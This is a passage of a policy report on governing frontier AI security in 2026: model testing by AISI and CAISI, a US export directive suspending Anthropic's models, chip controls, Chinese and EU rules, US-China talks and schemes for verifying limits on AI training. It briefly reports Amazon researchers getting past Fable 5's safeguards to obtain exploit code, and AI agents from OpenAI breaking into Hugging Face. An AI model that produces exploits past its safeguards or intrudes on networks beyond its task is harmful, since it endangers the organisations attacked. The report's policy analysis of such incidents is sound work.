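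Reassurance has to cover private companies too. In the United States, companies build the most powerful models, but the Defense Department has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore regard a company's breakthrough as the government's, even if US officials had little to do with it.

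AI Frontiers argues that such reassurance would fail, because Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. The objection is strong if Russia is certain that the United States will soon be able to dominate it. Patell and Guest agree that restraint would be very hard to demonstrate in that case. But they expect rivals to doubt whether AI can bring such an advantage, whether the United States will gain it, and whether the United States would want to use it against them. With those doubts, a promise that lowered rivals' fear only slightly might be enough to keep them from attacking.

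This uncertainty matters a great deal in the earlier example. Suppose a dominant rival would either keep splitting the prize equally or take all of it. If the weaker state is certain that its rival will become dominant, it prefers waiting to war only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the rival would keep splitting the prize equally. If it thinks the rival has only an even chance of becoming dominant, and expects the equal split to continue otherwise, a one-third chance that a dominant rival would keep splitting equally is enough.

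## What have governments done so far?

Governments have put most of their effort into countering AI-run cyber attacks, and few of their measures require AI companies to do anything. Their strictest controls are on computer chips. No government has publicly made the kind of commitment that Patell and Guest describe, which would prevent it from dominating its rivals later.

| Measure | Form | Who has to comply |
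|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's tests of new models, since 2023 | Voluntary arrangement | Nobody |
| US government tests of new models, since 2024 | Voluntary arrangement | Nobody |
| US executive order on AI security, June 2026 | Order | Federal agencies, but not AI companies |
| US directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Order, lifted after 18 days | Anthropic |
| Warnings from the Five Eyes (June 2026) and the NCSC (December 2026) | Advice | Nobody |
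| US controls on chip exports, since 2022 | Regulations with legal force | Exporters |
| China's rules on generative AI, since 2023 | Regulations with legal force | Companies serving the public in mainland China |
| EU's AI Act, in stages since 2024 | Law | Companies offering AI in the EU |

### Testing new models

AISI, part of Britain's science and technology department, relies on companies to give it their models voluntarily. According to Constantin, it tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, before the model's release. Those four days were enough to find that the model could take over AISI's hardest network. But AISI had no power to delay the launch, and OpenAI released the model a few days later. Most organisations heard about the result two weeks after the launch, when AISI published it on 1 December.

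In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By the end of 2025, the Labour government had not published a bill. A law could give AISI a right to see models before their release, and perhaps to delay the release. It would do less about open-weight models from abroad, because Britain could penalise a company like Moonshot for breaking it but could not recall published weights.

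AISI's American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, signed its first voluntary agreements in August 2024. By May 2026, it had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

The US centre has struggled since then. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In April, the government hired and fired one director within days. The next resigned after a few months and has no permanent replacement. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has also stopped publishing its findings.

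Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others think the arrangement might bring it more influence and money. An evaluator that publishes nothing can still inform its own government, but it does little to help hospitals prepare or to show a rival what American models can do.

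### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump planned to sign a broad order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* cites concern that the earlier version could make American AI less competitive.

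Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) puts the director of the NSA in charge of deciding, using classified tests, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A company may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

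Officials completed the detailed framework in August. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public does not know, among other things, which models the framework covers or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting what AI produces on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

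The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train their models to do well on published ones, but that doesn't justify hiding the thresholds or the list of partners. The NSA has the expertise for its central role, but giving it that role may also worry other states, because its job includes spying on them. The order calls for limits on how the government may use the models it receives, but foreign governments cannot check that it follows those limits, so they might prudently assume that American spies get the best hacking tools a month before anyone else.

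### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration showed that it could control a model's release without a licensing system. On 9 June, Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

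On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive required the company to block both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

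The Commerce Department issued the directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm also points out that an American company could break the rules if its own software passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was not dangerous, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in redeploying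 Fable 5, and the public has heard mainly its side of the dispute because, according to the company, the directive gave no details of the government's concern.

The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and computing power for testing. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic has described CAISI's view accurately, the case for the ban was weak from the start.

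At the administration's request, OpenAI also limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The general launch followed on 9 July. Such a request is hard to refuse when a competitor has just lost its newest product for 18 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

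The directive did little to protect against hackers. It could not affect open-weight models, and it took a tool away from defenders. The American partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, about a tenth of the four and a half months between its release and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it in AISI's tests. Foreign partners had to wait longer. Some American defenders had trouble getting access for other reasons. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that month that even parts of the NSA had lost the model.

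The directive also affected how other states see American AI companies. Anthropic's account mentions no exception for allies, so they now have a real example of the risk RUSI's commentary described, that a supplier's government could cut a country off. Rivals saw Washington decide within a day who could use a private company's model, which gives them another reason to treat the company's abilities as the US government's.

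### Warnings and help for defenders

On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint warning about frontier AI. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes them as saying that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Their sentence was about how quickly plans go out of date, although CBS News' headline, *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*, makes the warning sound like a forecast that AI would soon defeat existing defences. The agencies were right about how quickly plans go out of date, since within six months Artex was in wide use and AISI's hardest range had been beaten.

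The NCSC followed in December, calling for a response to the Zero Energy results and writing that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It wants organisations to reassess now whether they could withstand an attack.

The Five Eyes statement and the NCSC's call are both advice. Advice costs little and is unlikely to alarm a rival, because better defences do not threaten anyone. But an organisation with no spare staff or money cannot do much with a warning. Britain has begun to add legal duties. In November 2025, the government introduced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to bring data centres and companies that run other firms' IT under the country's security rules.

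In the United States, much of the practical help should come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It can order civilian federal agencies to fix known flaws, but it can only advise most private companies. Trump's order gave it 30 days to issue new directives, expand its AI-based defensive services, and help organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But CISA had already lost about a third of its staff during 2025, according to press reports, and these small organisations are the least able to manage without its help.

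The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check the findings and help distribute patches. It depends on voluntary cooperation from AI companies and infrastructure operators, and Anthropic has agreed to take part. Glasswing showed that AI finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, and the clearinghouse fits that problem better than any other American measure. It could stop several companies from reporting the same flaw to the same overworked volunteer. People must still write and install the patches, however, and the order provides no new money for that work. It tells officials to check whether existing grant programmes have money to spare, but only for finding flaws.

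### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. Its stated aim was to keep China from using the chips for advanced weapons, including nuclear weapons, and to speed up military decisions. The controls have also become a way to preserve the American lead in AI generally. Exporters who break them risk prosecution.

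The US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips in 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips that fell just under the original limits. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much wider rule that also covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May before companies had to comply.

In January 2026, the department began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. It had previously expected to refuse them. By the rules' measure of processing power, the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Sellers had to meet conditions such as keeping the total sold to China below half the total sold in the United States. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips remained off limits.

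Some evidence suggests that the controls have hurt Chinese AI companies. In 2024, DeepSeek's founder complained that his company's problem was getting advanced chips, not finding money. Smuggling has weakened the controls, although nobody knows by how much. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries or buy weaker ones made in China.

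The controls have not kept China's best models far behind. If better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to a third each year, a country with a tenth of its rival's computing power would be about two years behind, all else equal. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. At that rate, a rival with just 1.4 to 1.9 times as much computing power would have such a lead. Either Chinese developers have more chips for training than the controls were supposed to leave them, or they have made up for the shortage by using better methods, copying answers from other models and training their own models more narrowly. The real gap may also be larger because of unreleased American models.

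This comparison concerns the quality of individual models. The controls may do more to limit quantity, since a country with fewer chips can run fewer AI agents at once. If AI begins to automate research or weapons design, the number of agents a country can run could matter more than a few months' lag in model quality. The controls are therefore a poor way to stop hackers, who need only one model and some rented computers, but a better way to slow a rival country that wants to use AI to increase its power.

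Export controls on chips are the measure most likely to frighten China, because they are meant to produce the kind of growing disadvantage that can motivate a preventive attack. They also give China less to lose from a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories, since it cannot buy the best chips made there. Loosening the controls would ease those fears but narrow the lead that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have in reserve for safety work.

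China has shown it can retaliate in kind. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals that makers of electronics and weapons depend on. It planned closer scrutiny for advanced chips and AI with military uses. A month later, after Trump and Xi Jinping met, it suspended the rules for a year.

### China's rules and stated positions

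China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does, but mainly for different reasons. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies' internal research. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures forbid content that threatens state power or national unity. They do little about AI-enabled hacking, the danger that worries Western agencies most, because they set no limit on a model's hacking ability.

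In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee under the country's internet regulator published the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework is advisory and covers risks including automated cyber attacks, flaws that spread through open-source models, and AI that escapes human control. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, also commits the state in general terms to stronger monitoring of AI risks.

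A binding Chinese rule from 2021 may have more effect on other states. It requires companies that make or supply network products to report any vulnerability in them to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The stated purpose is to get flaws fixed, but Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the Chinese government could be using the reports to stockpile zero-days for its hackers. Companies that use AI to find flaws will have many more to report, so the rule could now give the ministry a much larger stock of them.

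In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China's foreign ministry argued that major countries should not seek absolute military advantage and should avoid upsetting the strategic balance. China's 2023 *Global AI Governance Initiative* opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that cut countries off from AI supplies, a clear reference to American export controls. These official positions are weak evidence of what China's armed forces are doing, but they show which American actions Beijing says it finds threatening.

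### The European Union's laws

The European Union has the most extensive binding rules on frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models' weights. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply.

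The requirement to protect model weights directly addresses the risk of theft, which American policy still leaves largely to the companies to prevent. But the Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not directly regulate AI in nuclear command or military cyber operations.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may do more for defenders. Since September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. From December 2027, they will also have to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. That should reduce the number of new devices that nobody can patch, though many old ones will stay in use.

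### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September 2026, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies and announced a voluntary accord under which they would police themselves. On 4 October he announced a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads this "Super Intelligence Force" and that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

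The force might help, because responsibility for AI security is spread over the NSA, CISA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, and its senior members could settle disputes that a small testing centre cannot. But Trump has announced no new powers for it over companies, and by November the administration had not said how it would check that companies were keeping to the accord. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Earlier that month he had told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

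The name "Super Intelligence Force" could cause trouble abroad. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, and Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that he has ordered the whole executive branch to do the same. In the debate over MAIM, the justification for sabotage is a rival's bid for superintelligence. Foreign analysts will probably understand that Trump means AI in general. But the head of American intelligence now leads a body whose declared purpose is to keep the country ahead in "Super Intelligence", and a nervous government might take the phrase literally.

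American military policy gives rivals more concrete grounds for concern. In the same week as the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that these systems must be robust and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the memorandum calls for protecting American models from theft and Chinese distillation. The memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling or changing an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government agrees.

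Those rules are meant to make military AI dependable, but they also mean that a company that discovered a dangerous fault in a deployed model would need permission to switch it off. On nuclear weapons, Congress declared in the defence act for 2025 that AI should not weaken the principle that humans must carry out a president's decision to use them. This statement of policy carries no penalty and does not rule out AI in warning systems. Other nuclear powers cannot inspect the systems to check that they follow the published rules and declaration.

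## Could rival states agree on limits and check that they are kept?

Rival states have agreed on several principles for AI but on almost nothing they could check. In their best-known promise, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the one-sentence commitment. It did not cover early warning or the choice of targets, and neither side offered a way to show that it was complying.

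### Promises without inspectors

The UN General Assembly has dealt with AI mainly through non-binding resolutions. In December 2024 it voted 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, to collect states' views on military AI. In 2025 it set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but limited both to non-military uses. Later that year it adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, without the support of the United States or Russia.

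In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the US, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace. Under these norms, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let anyone launch cyber attacks from their territory. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all UN members to follow them. The same day, hackers cut power in Ukraine, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

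Support for the closing statements of summits on military AI has declined. The United States and China both endorsed the first statement, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed the next one, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

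American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI under Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to restart the talks, according to Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first new session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

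Later that month, Xi visited Washington, and the two leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's fact sheet on the agreement, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same two points from the Chinese side. The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

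The United States and China disagreed even about what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides would call it "super intelligence", but a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of term (People's Daily, *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence*, 2026). They disagree more broadly about global governance. China wants the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, warned that the U.S.-China dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

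Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the public evidence for it is Bessent's word. The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

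The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". By that term they seem to mean good relations in general, one of the looser senses that Acton lists. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Five possible agreements

Analysts and officials have suggested agreements ranging from a hotline between governments to a halt to the most advanced AI research. The stricter the agreement, the more a state could gain by breaking it.

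| Agreement | What the parties would count | Who could check | What a cheat could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and incident notices | Incidents reported | The other state, if it finds out later | Time to hide a mistake |
| No cyber operations against nuclear command | Intruders discovered | The owner of the network | A way to delay or block retaliation |
| No release of dangerous models | Published weights | Anyone able to download and test them | Customers and influence abroad |
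| Limits on military AI | Decisions that a human approved | At present, only the armed forces concerned | Faster operations |
| A cap or halt on advanced training | Chips and the calculations they perform | Inspectors whom the owner lets in | Possibly a decisive strategic advantage |

### Hotlines and incident notices

A warning would help most after an accident. If a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American company, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a quick message from the Chinese government might keep the US government from assuming the break-in was deliberate. The message would be more believable if it arrived before the victim noticed the break-in, because a state caught spying would also want to call it an accident.

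In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents and an exchange of methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A week after the speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The governments would also depend on their companies, which usually learn of an incident first and may not want to report it.

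An agreement between Washington and Moscow is a good precedent for notices. Since 1988, each has agreed to tell the other at least a day before it launches a long-range ballistic missile. A state has little to lose by giving this notice, because the other side's satellites would detect the launch anyway. But a rival might never find out about an AI incident, and reporting one could reveal what a model can do and how badly its makers control it. States therefore probably won't volunteer many reports of embarrassing failures.

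A hotline also helps only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Keeping out of nuclear command

Two nuclear powers could promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks. The promise would have to cover spying as well as sabotage, because the two are hard to tell apart. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the installations every January.

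A list of off-limits networks would be harder to draw up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed forces, which includes integrating nuclear command and control. If one network carries both nuclear and conventional orders, declaring it off limits would also protect conventional operations. A rival is unlikely to accept that, so a state that wanted the ban would have to keep its nuclear systems more separate from its conventional ones.

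No state would let foreign inspectors into these networks, so each would have to look for intruders itself. If a state had a 30 per cent chance of finding any given intruder each year, that intruder would have a 34 per cent chance of staying hidden for three years, perhaps long enough to prepare an attack on the system. A state might also mistake a third country's intrusion for a breach of the agreement by its rival.

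The ban could still be useful, because many intrusions need a senior official's approval. A leader who has signed such an agreement has a reason to refuse, and knows that an intrusion, if discovered, would be harder to explain away as ordinary espionage.

### Joint rules against spreading dangerous models

Rival states have agreed before to keep dangerous technology away from others. In 1968, while they were on opposite sides of the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because neither wanted more nuclear powers. American and Chinese companies now make most of the leading AI models, and both countries have banks and hospitals that criminals could use these models to attack.

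Such a rule might forbid companies from publishing the weights of any model that could take over a network like Zero Energy. Violations would be unusually easy to detect, since publication is public and other governments could download and test the model. But they would detect a violation too late to undo it. The two countries would therefore have to test models before release, using methods that both accepted. The exchange that Bessent described could be a start.

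China would give up more than the United States under an agreement not to publish model weights, because its companies use open weights to win customers abroad, while the leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed. China might want something in return, such as access to chips. An agreement between the two countries would also not stop a third country from publishing a comparable model, or a thief from stealing the weights of a closed one.

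### Limits on military AI

The Shenzhen promise, as Bessent described it, shows why military AI is hard to limit. Nobody has defined a "major" operation or said what the human has to do. Human approval does not always prevent mistakes, since a person approved the shot when a Patriot battery brought down a British jet in 2003.

Inspectors could count drones, but they could not tell from the outside whether a person approves each attack. A drone that waits for approval during an inspection might attack without it after a software update. This difficulty helps explain why more than a decade of UN talks on autonomous weapons had produced no treaty by the end of 2025.

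Kimball agrees that human control is necessary but says it is not enough without agreed definitions and a way to hold states to account. He wants the nuclear powers to make a formal commitment, preferably a binding one, and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" in their command systems that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear use. He also wants military officials to report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices.

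The reports seem the most achievable of these. Fujimoto and Benz likewise think it may be too early for arms control on AI and see a role for confidence-building measures. These reduce risk through openness without limiting what a state may own. A government could, for example, describe how its officers check a computer's warning of an attack. A rival could not verify the description, but could ask probing questions about it and compare it with what the rival's own spies had learned. Independent auditors would need access to some of a state's best-kept secrets, and no nuclear power has offered that.

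### A cap or halt on advanced training

The most demanding proposals would limit how powerful AI may become. In 2025, researchers at MIRI proposed a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin. A looser treaty might allow runs of up to 10²⁶.

The lower the cap, the fewer chips a cheat would need to break it. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take 29,000 chips about 100 days. That is 0.6 per cent of the five million AI chips that Pruet and colleagues estimated were in the United States, so inspectors who lost track of one chip in a hundred could miss an illegal run. A run of 10²⁴ calculations would take just 290 chips the same time, and those would fit in one large room.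 The stricter cap is therefore much harder to enforce. MIRI's researchers wanted governments to monitor every group of more than about 16 such chips.

Better training methods would also weaken any fixed cap. If they reduced the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a cheater could match the results of a 10²⁶ run with about 3,200 chips instead of 29,000. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap and negotiate each reduction.

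It is also unclear what should count as training. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Producing those attempts uses chips much as answering customers' questions does, so a data centre that appeared to serve customers could be helping to train the next model.

The reward for cheating could be enormous. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught, and the chance of being caught is d. Cheating benefits the state on average if (1 − d)G is greater than dL, so d must be at least G/(G + L) to deter it. If the gain and loss are equal, inspectors need to catch half of all violations. If the gain is 19 times the loss, they need to catch 95 per cent. They must also catch them before the state gains a decisive strategic advantage, because it would then have little to fear from punishment.

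### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Inspectors would probably begin with the chips. A handful of factories make almost all the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details. An international body could record each chip as it left the factory and then check that it was still where its owner said. The chips already in use would be harder to find. Smugglers may have brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If those chips were as fast as an H100, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three weeks.

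Satellites and electricity records could help detect large data centres. A site with 29,000 chips would use about 40 megawatts, including cooling. That would stand out in a small country but not in the United States or China, where many ordinary data centres are larger.

Once inspectors had found a data centre, they would need to know what its chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would later hand over a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts to check whether the fingerprints matched. If 5 per cent of the record was false, 60 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of including a false part.

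The two sides would need to repeat the work on a computer they both trusted. The developer would also need to be sure that the inspectors could not steal its model weights. An accurate record of the declared chips would not show whether the developer had hidden others, so this method works only if the chip count is complete.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Inspectors would have less to do if hardware could verify or enforce compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposal to put a second processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. This "guarantee processor" could prove what the AI chip had done, or block uses that an agreement forbade. The rules are flexible because states could update them after installation. ARIA, a British government agency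 that funds speculative research, commissioned the report.

Rivals would first have to trust the guarantee processor's design. China already suspects American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied having built any. Aarne and Petrie mention similar suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. States could review an existing open-source design in detail or create a new one together. If neither worked, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and every device could contain both and lock if their outputs differed. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this raises the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the device's cost. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure, unless each built its own and one was put inside the other.

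A good design would be of little use if somebody altered the chips in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, foreign inspectors on site and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered devices. With 29,000 altered devices, enough for the 10²⁶ run, they would almost certainly pick one, although they would still have to recognise the alteration. With a single altered device, the chance would be only one in 1,000, and one device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system. The method is therefore much better at preventing a secret training project than theft.

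Nobody has yet built a guarantee processor that rival states trust. Engineers can check a processor's logic mathematically, but methods for protecting a device from an owner who has years to open it are less developed. Millions of existing chips also lack a guarantee processor and would need other kinds of monitoring until they wore out. Aarne and Petrie think states could introduce a basic version fairly quickly with existing technology, and reach a very high level of assurance given enough time. They expect small amounts of unregistered computing to remain, which they consider tolerable because the most powerful models need much more. That is reasonable for a cap on training, but the cap would not help against hackers who run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro on a few rented machines.

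The states would also have to agree on who controls the updates, because a state that could change the rules alone could switch off its rival's AI. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring several states to approve each change, with a basic set of rules to fall back on if they disagree. This would give each of those states a veto, so the rules might stay the same while the technology changed.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

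Arms control with the Soviet Union worked partly because inspectors could measure weapons. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, cite the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25 but carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. No instrument can show that an AI model is harmless. Researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside models, but Fujimoto and Benz think the methods are too immature to provide evidence that all experts would accept.

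An article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison describes three other differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments built nuclear weapons, but companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical facilities, while AI is digital. AI also changes much faster, which is a serious problem for negotiators. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons took 30 months, from November 1969 to May 1972. If AI agents' time horizons in hacking keep doubling every 4.7 months, they will grow more than 80-fold in 30 months.

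A model's weights are easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that satellites can see, and running many copies also takes a lot of chips. Nuclear treaties faced a similar problem because warheads are small and easy to hide. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which satellites could count. No treaty has ever included checks on how many warheads the two countries keep in storage. An AI agreement could similarly limit chips rather than models.

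The civilian uses of AI are a bigger obstacle to verification. Counting missile silos reveals no commercial secrets, but inspecting AI chips could, because most of them do ordinary work for private companies. Chemical weapons may be a better comparison. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, inspectors visit civilian factories because some chemicals are used to make both pesticides and nerve agents. Companies accepted these inspections, and the convention's members have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. Inspecting a dual-use industry can make cheating harder, but it doesn't rule it out. Syria joined the convention in 2013, declared a stockpile and kept using chemical weapons.

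### Is agreement realistic?

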